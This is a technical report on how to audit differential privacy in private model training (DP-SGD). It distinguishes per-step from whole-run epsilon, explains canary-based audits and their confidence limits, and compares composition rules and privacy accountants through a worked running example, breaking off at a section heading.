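# Per-step privacy estimates and the total epsilon of a trained model

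## Background: private training and what an audit does

Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any single record in its input. The US Census Bureau used it for the published tables of the 2020 census, Apple used it to learn its users' preferences, and Google used it for the models that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. In machine learning, it limits what a trained model can reveal about the people whose photographs, messages or medical records were used to train it. The main parameter is epsilon (ε), and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection.

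A mathematical proof can give an upper bound on a training method's epsilon. An auditor can attack the training and use the attack's success rate to calculate a lower bound. Training takes thousands of steps, but many audits measure only one. The epsilon of a single step is different from the epsilon of the whole run, and the two are easily confused.

### The definition, in symbols and in odds

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

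Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities are over the algorithm's randomness, with the data held fixed. Either dataset can be D, so the inequality must hold in both directions.

"Neighbouring" has more than one meaning in the literature. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) calls two datasets neighbours if they are identical except that one has an extra record. This is the add/remove definition, which this report uses. Other papers replace one record with another, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Census Bureau had to use the replacement definition because it had already published the exact population, 331,449,281, which revealed the number of records. Replacing a record amounts to removing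 one and adding another, so the same algorithm can have about twice the epsilon under the replacement definition. An auditor who plants an extra record should compare the result with an epsilon proved for the add/remove definition.

When δ = 0, epsilon limits how much an attacker can learn from the output about whether one person's record was in the dataset. Even if the attacker already knows everyone else's data, seeing the output can multiply the odds that the record was included by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker who starts with a probability of 50 percent can reach at most 73 percent. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,980, and the same attacker can reach 99.97 percent. An attacker who starts at 0.1 percent can reach about 0.27 percent at ε = 1 and about 75 percent at ε = 8.

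These are upper limits, and most outputs move the odds by less. People accept an ε as high as 8 because lower values reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes results from around 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best model with ε near 1 classified 60 percent of the images correctly, and passing 80 percent required an ε of about 8.

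Delta (δ) caps the probability of an output that only one of the two datasets could have produced, which would tell the attacker which dataset was used. Kifer and colleagues point out that δ is not, as people often assume, the probability that the odds shift by more than a factor of e^ε. Gaussian noise never produces an output that rules out one dataset, so for methods that rely on it, δ is a small slack in the inequality. Any given amount of noise satisfies the inequality for a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so an epsilon quoted without its delta is incomplete.

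### One step of private training

Ordinary training uses gradient descent. For each record in a small batch, it computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the model's error on that record, and then moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) changes this procedure to limit how much any one record can affect the model. Abadi and colleagues made it practical for neural networks, and it remains the standard method.

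1. Draw a batch. Each record enters with probability q, the sampling rate, independently of all the others.
2. Clip. Compute each drawn record's gradient g. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise. To every coordinate of the sum, add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
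5. Update. Divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Clipping ensures that no single record can move the sum by more than C. The noise then hides a movement of that size. Clipping without noise gives no formal privacy guarantee.

The running example uses the settings with which Abadi and colleagues illustrated their method: σ = 4, q = 0.01, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001. If the dataset held 60,000 records, a batch would contain 600 on average. Each record would enter about 100 of the 10,000 batches, and an outsider would not know which ones. Each time, the record would shift the sum by at most C, and the noise added to the sum would have a standard deviation of 4C.

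A proof of this whole run's epsilon first bounds the privacy loss of each noisy update. Software called an accountant then combines these bounds using the rules of composition. The proven total therefore holds even against an attacker who sees all 10,000 updates and may know or choose all the other records. The only things hidden from this attacker are the noise values and which batches contained the record in question.

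Real attackers rarely see every training step, because most developers release only the final model. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversary Instantiation* why the proof assumes this access anyway. Mathematicians can directly analyse the final parameters of convex models, a simple class whose error surface has no separate valleys. Nobody had a comparable general technique for deep networks, so the analysis had to go step by step. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) describe the same obstacle in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*.

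### An audit as a guessing game

Differential privacy is defined in terms of an attacker who tries to tell two datasets apart, and an audit carries out this attack. In the version of Nasr and colleagues, a "crafter" picks a dataset and one additional record, the canary. A trainer flips a coin to decide whether to include the canary in training. A "distinguisher" then examines the output of training and guesses whether the canary was included. In the simplest case, the distinguisher computes the model's error on the canary and guesses "present" if the error is low, since models tend to do better on records they have trained on.

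Each round yields one guess, so the auditor plays many rounds and computes two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of rounds without the canary in which the auditor guessed "present". The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of rounds with the canary in which the auditor guessed "absent".

The step from these rates to an epsilon is short. Let S be the set of outputs that lead to the guess "present". Such an output occurs with probability 1 − FNR when the canary is in the data and with probability FPR when it is not. Put both into the definition:

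1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and so ε ≥ log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

The logarithm is the natural one. The same argument applied to the guess "absent" gives the mirror image:

ε ≥ log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR).

Both inequalities hold, so the auditor reports the larger of the two values. Coin-flip guessing, with both error rates at one half, gives zero. An attack with an FPR of 10 percent and an FNR of 40 percent gives log(0.6/0.1), about 1.8, from one formula and about 0.8 from the other, so the auditor would report 1.8. An auditor can reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other by changing how often the distinguisher guesses "present", and some settings give a much larger epsilon than others. The trade-off curve records the lowest FNR any attack can achieve at each FPR.

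Because the observed error rates are only estimates, auditors replace each with an upper confidence limit, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method, which computes an exact limit from the number of errors and the number of trials. Nasr and colleagues, for example, attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with a proven ε of 4, using an ordinary random image as the canary and 1,000 repetitions. The attack detected the canary in 1.7 percent of the runs that contained it and raised a false alarm in 0.2 percent of the others. Used directly, those rates give an epsilon of about 2.1, but with the confidence limits the result was 0.31.

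### Why the two numbers need not meet

An epsilon from a proof is an upper bound, because the proof covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attack. An epsilon from an audit is a lower bound. The auditor runs one attack on one or a few pairs and shows, at a stated confidence, that the algorithm leaks at least that much. The algorithm's true epsilon lies between the two bounds. A successful attack is lasting evidence of leakage, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where people gain confidence in a cipher by trying to break it, and call it hopeless to anticipate all future attacks.

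If an audit's lower bound on epsilon exceeds the claimed upper bound, there is an error somewhere. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the open-source code of a new private training method that appeared to outperform its rivals by a factor of 30. They found, with far more than 99.99 percent confidence, that the leakage exceeded the claimed epsilon, so the guarantee was false.

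An audit's lower bound is usually below the proven epsilon, often by a wide margin, and the auditor has to explain the gap. The proof may be loose, as proofs were for years. According to Jagielski and colleagues, by 2020 better mathematics had cut the provable epsilon of DP-SGD by factors of more than 1,000 from the naive calculation, with no change to the algorithm. The proof may also be loose for the released model in particular, because it assumes an attacker who sees every training step.

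A measured epsilon can also fall below the proven one because the attack is weak, which largely explains the 0.31 measured against a proven 4. When Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker more of the powers that the proof allows, up to choosing the whole dataset and inserting gradients directly, the measured epsilon on a set of handwritten digits rose until it matched the proven value of 2. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, saw the same effect outside DP-SGD, in a system that generates synthetic text from users' noisy votes. Its proven epsilon was 1.695. An attack with an ordinary user as the canary measured about 0.27, and an attack with a user whose data consisted of random character strings measured 1.11. Both attacks tested the same mechanism with a million trials for each hypothesis, so chance explains little of the difference.

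Too few trials can leave a gap between an audit's lower bound and the proven epsilon, even with a perfect attack. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that 500 trials without a single error can certify an epsilon of at most 4.54 at 99 percent confidence. Nasr and colleagues put the limit for 1,000 trials at 5.60, at 95 percent confidence. By the same arithmetic, confirming a leak of ε = 8 would take about 11,000 models trained with the canary and as many without, all guessed correctly. Auditors can avoid the retraining by planting many canaries in a single model, but they still have limited evidence. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Detectability without Interference* (2026), every type of canary gave a lower bound close to zero for models with a proven ε of 1, and the results varied widely between runs.

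When an audit measures an epsilon far below the proven one, it can be hard to tell why. Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that periodically drops the records that look most like outliers, including planted canaries. The proven epsilon stays the same, but a broad set of audits that plant unusual images and inspect the final model then measures an epsilon near zero. The filtered training may leak less than the proof allows, or the existing audits may have a blind spot, and they leave both explanations open. I would not report a lower epsilon on such evidence, and they do not either; they describe their measure as resistance to a current suite of attacks.

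### Four quantities that share one name

Training thousands of models takes a lot of computing. The experiments behind the 0.31 figure took 3,000 GPU-hours, even for small networks. This leads auditors to test single steps, because one training run contains thousands of them and each can serve as a trial. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* to cut the number of runs from thousands to two. But an epsilon can then describe either one step or the whole run, and it can come from either a proof or an attack, so authors use the same name for four different numbers.

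| | From the proof (upper bound) | From an attack (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | Per-step theoretical epsilon: follows from σ and δ, and also from q if the record is in the batch only by chance | Per-step empirical epsilon: an attack on the noisy output of single steps |
| **Whole run** | Total theoretical epsilon: an accountant composes all the steps, 10,000 in the running example | Total empirical epsilon: an attack on complete training runs |

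Both entries for a single step are ambiguous unless the auditor also states whether the canary was certain to be in the batch or was included with probability q. In the running example, q is 1 in 100.

Auditors also fill the lower right-hand cell by calculation. They measure a single step and use an accountant to extrapolate a total. They have not measured this total on a finished model, and whether it is still a lower bound depends on how the measured step relates to the other 9,999.

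## What a measurement of one training step shows

An auditor who attacks a single step works directly on the noisy sum of gradients, before thousands of other updates obscure a record's influence. Because the auditor also runs the training, they can insert any gradient and inspect every update. The privacy proof already assumes an attacker who can do both. Nasr and colleagues' 2023 procedure relies on these two abilities and has become the standard way to audit a step.

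### Collecting the scores

The canary in this procedure is usually a gradient instead of a record. A "Dirac" gradient, which is zero everywhere except at one randomly chosen entry where it equals the clipping limit C, worked slightly better than the alternatives. Its length is therefore C, the most that any record can contribute after clipping.

1. Draw two batches independently from the training data, then clip and sum the gradients of each.
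2. Add the canary to the second sum with probability q_c, the canary's own sampling rate.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise to both sums.
4. Take the dot product of each noisy sum with the canary. For a Dirac canary, this means reading off one entry of the sum and multiplying it by C.
5. Store the two results as scores, and continue training from the sum without the canary.

Suppose the canary always enters the second sum, so that q_c = 1. After division by C², the scores without the canary scatter around 0 and those with it scatter around 1, both with standard deviation σ. The other records barely affect the scores, because each record's gradient is spread over many entries and little of it falls in the one the auditor reads. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked this on CIFAR-10 models in *Let's Ask Gauss* by comparing canary-free scores, added up over a whole run, with pure noise of the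 same size. The two agreed except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores to compare.

In the running example σ is 4, so the scores form two bell curves of width 4 whose centres lie 1 apart. The curves overlap almost completely, so an attacker learns very little from a single score.

### Ten thousand scores, one step

A run of 10,000 steps yields 10,000 scores with the canary and 10,000 without, for about twice the computing of ordinary training. The auditor pools the scores in each group and counts the errors. Although the result draws on every update of the run, it describes the privacy of a single step, because each score comes from one noisy sum and each guess is about whether the canary was in that sum. Collecting more scores makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the quantity being estimated. The centres of the two bell curves lie 1/σ standard deviations apart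 whether the auditor collects a hundred scores or a million.

An attacker who wanted to know whether a record took part in the whole run would add up the same scores, so that the small shifts accumulate. An auditor who pools the scores doesn't add them up, and step 5 of the procedure keeps the canary out of the model, so nothing carries over from one measured step to the next.

Pooling also treats all steps as alike. This is accurate for a Dirac gradient, because the canary's length and the size of the noise stay the same at every step. But the gradient of a canary image changes as the model learns. Nasr and colleagues found that, for canary images, the first 250 steps of a 2,500-step run gave a larger lower bound on epsilon than all the steps together. A pooled figure from such an audit therefore combines stronger and weaker steps.

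Nasr and colleagues set q_c to 1 in most of their experiments to test the clipping and the noise separately from the sampling of batches. An audit with q_c = 1 measures the privacy loss of a step that is certain to contain the record. In real training, the running example's record enters a given batch with probability 0.01, so the privacy loss of a step is much smaller. González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025) also use q_c = 1 in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, and they warn that their per-step figure leaves out both composition and amplification by subsampling.

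### From error rates to μ

The auditor now has to turn two overlapping groups of scores into an epsilon. Nasr and colleagues do this with the trade-off curve, which Dong, Roth and Su made the basis of a definition of privacy in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). Let P be the distribution of the output without the record and Q the distribution with it. At a false positive rate of α, the value of the curve is

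T(α) = the smallest FNR among all tests with FPR ≤ α.

If P and Q are identical, an attacker can do no better than guess at random, and the curve is the straight line FNR = 1 − FPR. The further the curve falls below that line, the more an attacker can learn from the output.

An (ε, δ) guarantee also rules out a region of error rates, but the region's boundary consists of straight lines. The boundary for Gaussian noise is a smooth curve that touches those lines only at very small error rates. At other error rates, even the best possible attack against Gaussian noise looks weak by the (ε, δ) standard.

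Gaussian DP describes the smooth curve with one number. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling its two output distributions apart is at least as hard as telling apart two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by μ. In symbols,

T(α) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Solving for μ turns an attack's error rates into an estimate:

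μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

If the auditor guesses "present" whenever a score exceeds a threshold z, then 1 − FPR = Φ(z/σ) and FNR = Φ((z − 1)/σ), so the formula gives μ = z/σ − (z − 1)/σ = 1/σ. With exact error rates, every threshold therefore gives the same μ, which is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations.

A μ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

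The auditor fixes δ and solves for ε. In the running example, μ = 0.25 and δ = 0.00001 give ε ≈ 0.93, the proven epsilon of one step that is certain to contain the record. One noisy update can therefore raise the odds that the record was present by a factor of up to about 2.5, apart from the slack that δ allows.

### Why 1,000 scores can replace 100 million

The previous section's formula, ε ≥ log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR), gives a lower bound on epsilon directly from the error rates. The table applies both methods to the running example's step, with exact error rates for four thresholds.

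| Threshold | FPR | FNR | ε from the direct formula | μ | ε by way of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 23% | 69% | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 96% | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 15.3 | 0.0065% | 99.98% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

The direct formula reaches 0.93 only at a threshold of about 15.3, almost four standard deviations out. A score passes that threshold about 6.5 times in 100,000 without the canary and 17.5 times with it. In 10,000 steps, the auditor would expect fewer than one such score without the canary and about two with it. The auditor needs a very large number of scores to show reliably that one rate is more than double the other. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods, the direct formula needed 100 million observations to come close to the theoretical epsilon, and the method that uses μ needed 1,000.

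The saving comes from assuming that the scores are Gaussian. The auditor measures how far apart the two groups are in the middle, where scores are plentiful, and uses the known shape of a Gaussian to calculate how they behave in the tails. If the scores aren't Gaussian, the calculation can be badly wrong. For example, a mechanism might answer only "present" or "absent" and be wrong 45 percent of the time. An attacker who relies on its answers has the error rates in the first row of the table, so the calculation through μ would again give a lower bound of 0.93. But the mechanism's true epsilon is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, so the reported bound would be more than four times the true value.

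A step with q_c = 1 comes close to meeting the assumption because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise and the auditor controls the canary. An auditor looking for bugs, however, is also testing the noise. The assumption is also less reliable for finished models, whose scores result from thousands of training steps. Modi and colleagues point out that several audits reported nearly tight results by extrapolating along a Gaussian curve, which can inflate the estimate and sacrifice formal correctness. They also extrapolate for their headline figures, to make their own method look as bad as possible, and publish the results without extrapolation in an appendix.

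The smaller a step's μ, the more scores an auditor needs to distinguish its leakage from zero. In the running example, 1,000 scores per group would typically give error rates near 45 percent, with upper confidence limits near 48 percent. Those limits support a μ of only about 0.09 and an epsilon of about 0.3. With 10,000 scores per group, the typical result is a μ of 0.20 and an epsilon of about 0.73.

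### Choosing the threshold

Trying every threshold and reporting the best result makes the bound technically invalid, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledged when they did so. The threshold cancels out of the formula for μ, but with a finite number of scores, each threshold gives a slightly different estimate, and the highest is often one that chance has pushed up.

In October 2026, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues measured this error in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* by simulating audits of Gaussian scores whose true μ they knew. A 95 percent lower bound should exceed the true value at most 5 percent of the time. When they chose the best threshold on the same scores used to compute the bound, the bound exceeded the true value in up to 19.4 percent of audits, and collecting more scores made the problem worse.

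They then recomputed the white-box audit of Nasr and colleagues on CIFAR-10, whose figures are for whole training runs. The average lower bound fell from 6.83 to 5.38 at a proven epsilon of 8, and from 0.54 to 0.04 at a proven epsilon of 1. Some of the drop occurs because the corrected methods are conservative. Their lower bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 1 percent of the simulated audits, when 5 percent was allowed. An ideal valid method would give a figure somewhere between the original and corrected bounds.

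Dorseuil and colleagues suggest splitting the scores into five parts, choosing a threshold on one part and using the other four to compute the bound. The auditor repeats this for each part and reports the largest of the five bounds, after making each one strict enough to allow for picking the largest. For a single step, the auditor can use a simpler method and fix the threshold halfway between the two bell curves before collecting any scores, because they know in advance where the curves should lie.

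### Detection ceilings

Confidence limits matter most when an attack makes no errors. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an attack that detects the canary once in N trials and never raises a false alarm. The direct formula then divides by zero, so the estimated epsilon is infinite. Two more trials, with one false positive and one false negative, could reduce the estimate to zero.

The Clopper–Pearson limit prevents this, and it also caps what an audit can report. For 95 percent confidence overall, the auditor allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each of the two rates. After n trials without an error, the upper limit on a rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n. With 100 trials per side this is 3.6 percent, and the direct formula gives

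log((1 − 0.00001 − 0.036)/0.036) ≈ 3.3.

The detection ceiling for 100 trials per side is 3.3, so no attack can certify a larger epsilon from that many trials, even against a mechanism with no privacy at all. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 5.6 for 1,000 trials, as in the previous section, and about 7.9 for 10,000. The ceiling grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, so each tenfold increase adds only 2.3.

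The Gaussian assumption greatly raises the largest epsilon that a given number of trials can show. The same 1,000 errorless trials per side give a μ of about 5.4, or an epsilon of about 36. Nasr and colleagues, who used a Bayesian interval that is less strict than Clopper–Pearson, put the maximum at 44 for this number of trials. They measured 41 when they trained models with a clipping limit of 10 and no noise and examined only the finished models. Training without noise has no finite epsilon, so the 41 mostly reflects the number of models they trained.

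In a step audit like the running example, the rarity of informative scores limits the direct formula, and the ceiling seldom does. Ten thousand steps allow a direct epsilon of up to 7.9, and the true value is 0.93.

### Newer estimators

Counting errors at a threshold loses information because a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. Agrawal and colleagues instead estimate the mean and variance of each group of scores, construct a region that contains the true values with 95 percent confidence, and report the smallest epsilon in that region. Their experiments apply this to scores summed over a run, but the idea also helps with single steps. If the auditor knows σ and compares the two average scores, 10,000 scores per group in the running example typically support an epsilon of about 0.83, compared with 0.73 from counting errors.

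González and colleagues let the auditor stop early by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that a step satisfies a given epsilon. The auditor starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each new pair of scores. If the claim is true, the expected fortune never grows, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The auditor can check after every bet and reject the claim as soon as the fortune reaches 20. On a non-private implementation of DP-SGD, the test rejected a per-step epsilon of 0.01 after 60 observations on average.

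González and colleagues report that the method performs poorly for epsilons above about 0.6. After 2,500 observations, it had certified only 0.59 for the same non-private implementation. The limit can be lower for Gaussian steps because the test compares the bulk of the two distributions. In the running example, the bulk differs so little that the test could never certify more than about 0.20, the value that the direct formula gives at the midpoint threshold. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) extends early stopping to claims about a whole trade-off curve, such as a claimed μ, and applies it to step-by-step scores from canaries in one training run.

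Auditors can also estimate the curve without assuming its shape. Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, smooth the two groups of outputs into estimated densities and compute the trade-off curve from their ratio. To test a claimed curve, they find the point where the estimate falls furthest below it and use a classifier to put a confidence region around the error rates there. The method requires no knowledge of the mechanism, so it would expose the lying mechanism described above. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, also avoid the Gaussian assumption, but they audit finished models and estimate Rényi divergence, a different measure of privacy loss.

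An assumption-free estimate of the per-step epsilon at δ = 0.00001 is limited by the same shortage of scores in the tail as the direct formula. An auditor with 10,000 scores per group can check that the middle of each distribution looks Gaussian, but would have only two or three scores in total beyond the threshold of 15.3, where the epsilon of 0.93 becomes visible.

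## Composition: how the losses of many steps add up

An attacker who sees every update of a training run can combine clues that are almost worthless individually into decisive evidence. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for health insurance and may see how many of its staff are receiving cancer treatment. One total reveals little about any one person. But if the total rises on the day an employee takes time off for a medical appointment, comparing the totals before and after reveals a great deal about that employee.

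Composition rules bound what a series of outputs can reveal together, given a bound on what each reveals alone. The calculations below assume the record is in every batch of the running example. In the real run, random sampling makes the total far smaller, as the next section explains.

### Why weak evidence accumulates

Suppose an attacker adds up the scores of 100 steps in the running example. Without the canary, the sum centres on 0. With it, the sum centres on 100, up from 1 for a single score. The noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √100, from 4 to 40. The two centres are now 100/40 = 2.5 standard deviations apart, so μ has risen from 0.25 to 2.5. With the threshold halfway between the centres, the attacker guesses wrong 45 percent of the time from one score and 11 percent of the time from the sum.

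No attack on these 100 scores does better than adding them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test between two known distributions compares the log-likelihood ratio with a threshold. Here, that is the logarithm of how many times more probable the output is with the record than without it. For independent steps, these log-likelihood ratios add. For a Gaussian step, the log-likelihood ratio is a straight-line function of the score, so summing the scores is equivalent to summing the log-likelihood ratios.

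An attacker who turns each score into a yes-or-no guess before combining them loses some of this evidence. Each guess is right about 55 percent of the time, so 100 steps yield about 55 guesses of "present" with the canary and 45 without it. The standard deviation is about 5 either way, so the centres are only about 2.0 standard deviations apart. The attacker would need nearly 160 steps of guesses to match 100 steps of scores. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* includes the general principle that processing an output can make the two cases harder to tell apart, but never easier.

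### Basic and advanced composition

Basic composition is the simplest rule. If each step has its own (ε, δ) guarantee, the whole run has a guarantee with

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k and δ_total = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k.

When every δ is zero, each step's likelihood ratio is at most e^ε. The ratio for the whole run is the product of the steps' ratios, so the exponents add. The rule also covers runs in which each step depends on the outputs of earlier steps, as in training, where each gradient depends on the current parameters.

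Each step in the running example has ε = 0.926 (before rounding to 0.93) at δ = 0.00001. Over 10,000 steps, basic composition gives a total ε of 9,260 at δ = 0.1. A δ of 0.1 is useless at any ε, because an algorithm that published the entire dataset one time in ten would satisfy it.

Steinke shows that basic composition gives the best possible bound when δ is zero. With Laplace noise, a common alternative to Gaussian noise, some outputs reach the maximum likelihood ratio at every step. They occur only if the noise is positive at all k steps, which has probability 2^−k, or less than one in 10^30 for 100 steps. A small δ lets the analyst ignore such outputs.

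Advanced composition exploits this. It treats the log-likelihood ratio of a step as a random quantity, the privacy loss. If a step satisfies ε with δ = 0, its privacy loss always lies between −ε and ε, and Steinke proves that its average is at most ε²/2. Over many steps the averages add and the fluctuations partly cancel, so the total rarely comes near kε. The rule is

ε_total = ½ Σε_t² + √(2 log(1/δ′) · Σε_t²), with δ_total = Σδ_t + δ′,

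where the analyst chooses the extra slack δ′.

Advanced composition gives a much smaller total epsilon than basic composition when each step's epsilon is small. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each and δ′ = 0.00001, basic composition gives 100 and advanced composition gives 5.3. In the running example, advanced composition only cuts the total by about half, to about 4,730. The first term contributes about 4,290 and the second about 444, and δ is still 0.1. An older form of the theorem, which Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) state in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, gives a larger epsilon than basic composition here because its main term, kε(e^ε − 1), is more than 14,000.

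### Gaussian composition

Both rules work from a summary of the step, its (ε, δ) pair. An analyst who knows that the noise is Gaussian can work from μ, and then the arithmetic is exact:

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²).

Together, the 10,000 noisy sums form one long list of numbers with equal Gaussian noise on each. The record shifts the list by a fixed distance at each step. These shifts are at right angles to one another, so their squared lengths add by Pythagoras' theorem. Only the length of the total shift matters, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction.

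For k equal steps, the total μ grows in proportion to the square root of k. In the running example, μ = 0.25 × √10,000 = 25, which converts to ε ≈ 418 at δ = 0.00001. This epsilon is less than a twentieth of the one from basic composition, and its δ is 10,000 times smaller.

The distribution of the privacy loss explains the difference. For one Gaussian step, the loss is Gaussian with mean 1/(2σ²) = 0.031 and standard deviation 1/σ = 0.25. The loss exceeds 0.926 in fewer than 2 steps in 10,000, yet basic composition adds 0.926 for every step. Over the whole run, the total loss is Gaussian with mean 312.5 and standard deviation 25, so 418 is a little over four standard deviations above the mean.

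An epsilon of 418 is exact for this case, but it offers no protection because it allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 10^181. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* describes a μ of 6 as promising almost nothing, and here μ is 25. If the record were in every batch, an attacker who saw every update could detect it with near certainty.

### Convolving privacy loss distributions

Most mechanisms, such as a step that includes the record only with probability q, aren't exactly Gaussian. Each step still has a privacy loss distribution (PLD), and the losses of successive steps still add. Because these losses are independent, an analyst who knows the PLDs can convolve them to get the exact distribution of the total loss.

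The accountant of Gopi and colleagues does this in four stages.

1. Cut off the extreme tails of each step's PLD and place the rest on an evenly spaced grid, keeping its average unchanged.
2. Apply the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that turns convolution into multiplication. For 10,000 identical steps, the accountant raises the transform to the power of 10,000.
3. Transform back to obtain the PLD of the whole run.
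4. Read off δ for any ε, using δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L))], where L is the total privacy loss.

Cutting the tails and using a grid introduce errors, but Gopi and colleagues prove limits on them. The accountant therefore computes an upper and a lower bound on the true epsilon, which nearly coincided in their tests. For k identical steps, the computing time grows roughly with the square root of k. They say a typical training run takes 1,000 to 300,000 steps.

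Older accounting methods simplify the calculation. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant bounds averages of exponentials of the privacy loss, which multiply over steps and so are easy to track. This method, later recast as Rényi accounting, gives a valid but loose upper bound. In the running example, a simple related method, concentrated differential privacy, gives an epsilon of about 432, while the exact figure is 418. Another method uses the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small losses approaches a Gaussian, to estimate a single μ for the run. Gopi and colleagues tested Rényi accounting and the central limit method with a sampling rate of 0.001 and a noise multiplier of 0.8. The first significantly overestimated epsilon and the second significantly underestimated it. The underestimate is the more serious fault because it isn't an upper bound.

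The table applies the rules to the running example with the total δ held at 0.00001. At that total, basic and advanced composition require a δ of about one in a billion per step, which raises the per-step epsilon to about 1.4.

| Rule | Input for each step | Total ε at δ = 0.00001, record in every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | one (ε, δ) pair | about 14,000 |
| Advanced composition | one (ε, δ) pair | about 10,500 |
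| Gaussian composition | μ | about 418 |
| Convolution | the full PLD | about 418 |

### Why one (ε, δ) pair is not enough

A better analysis cannot close the gap between 418 and the figures above it if its input is a single (ε, δ) pair, because very different mechanisms can share a pair. For example, one mechanism reveals whether the record was present with probability 0.00001, and otherwise answers "present" or "absent" and is right 71.6 percent of the time. It has exactly the same guarantee as the Gaussian step, ε = 0.926 at δ = 0.00001, but a guess from the Gaussian step is right only 55 percent of the time. After 100 steps, the first mechanism's answers separate the two cases by about 9.6 standard deviations, while the Gaussian scores separate them by 2.5.

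Steinke proves that this answering mechanism is the worst one with its pair, because by processing its answers one can simulate any other mechanism that has the same guarantee. A rule that takes only the pair as input must therefore give a bound that holds for this mechanism. Ten thousand steps of it have a total ε of about 4,360 at a δ of about 0.1, so no such rule can give a lower total at that δ. Advanced composition gives 4,730, which is within 10 percent of this limit.

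An analyst could pick a different pair from the Gaussian step's curve, but Gopi and colleagues point out that any single choice gives a worse total than the mechanism deserves. Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026), in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, work out what an analyst gains by using two pairs at once. In one of their examples, each step satisfies both ε = 0.3 at δ = 0 and ε = 0.15 at δ = 0.02. Each pair is loose on its own:

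- With only ε = 0.3 at δ = 0, the analyst must assume that every step leaks as much as a yes-or-no answer with ε = 0.3.
- With only ε = 0.15 at δ = 0.02, the analyst must allow a 2 percent chance at each step that the record is exposed outright, which adds up to 33 percent over 20 steps.

Cadir and colleagues show that the worst mechanism satisfying both pairs is a random mixture. In this example, their formula makes it a yes-or-no answer with ε = 0.3 a quarter of the time and ε = 0.15 the rest of the time. Over 20 steps, the mixture has a μ of roughly 0.9, compared with 1.3 for ε = 0.3 throughout. Earlier methods of combining the two pairs came close to the exact answer for 3 steps but were clearly looser at 20.

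Cadir and colleagues also use two pairs to bound a Gaussian step from above and below, and the resulting bounds on 10 steps with μ = 1 were close to the exact curve. They expect more pairs to tighten the bounds, though they have proved the result only for two. Convolution already gives bounds as tight as the user wants, but they consider it harder to use and expect it to need more computation.

A single (ε, δ) pair is also a poor summary of the final result. In an example from *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, ten steps with ε = 0.316 and δ = 0 each have a combined trade-off curve within 0.013 of the Gaussian curve for μ = 1. At δ = 0.001, their smallest valid epsilon is 2.89. That pair alone would allow an attack to detect the record 90 percent of the time with a false positive rate of 5 percent, but the true limit at that false positive rate is about 26 percent. An accountant should therefore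 keep the whole curve or PLD and convert to an (ε, δ) pair only after the last step.

### Steps of unequal loss

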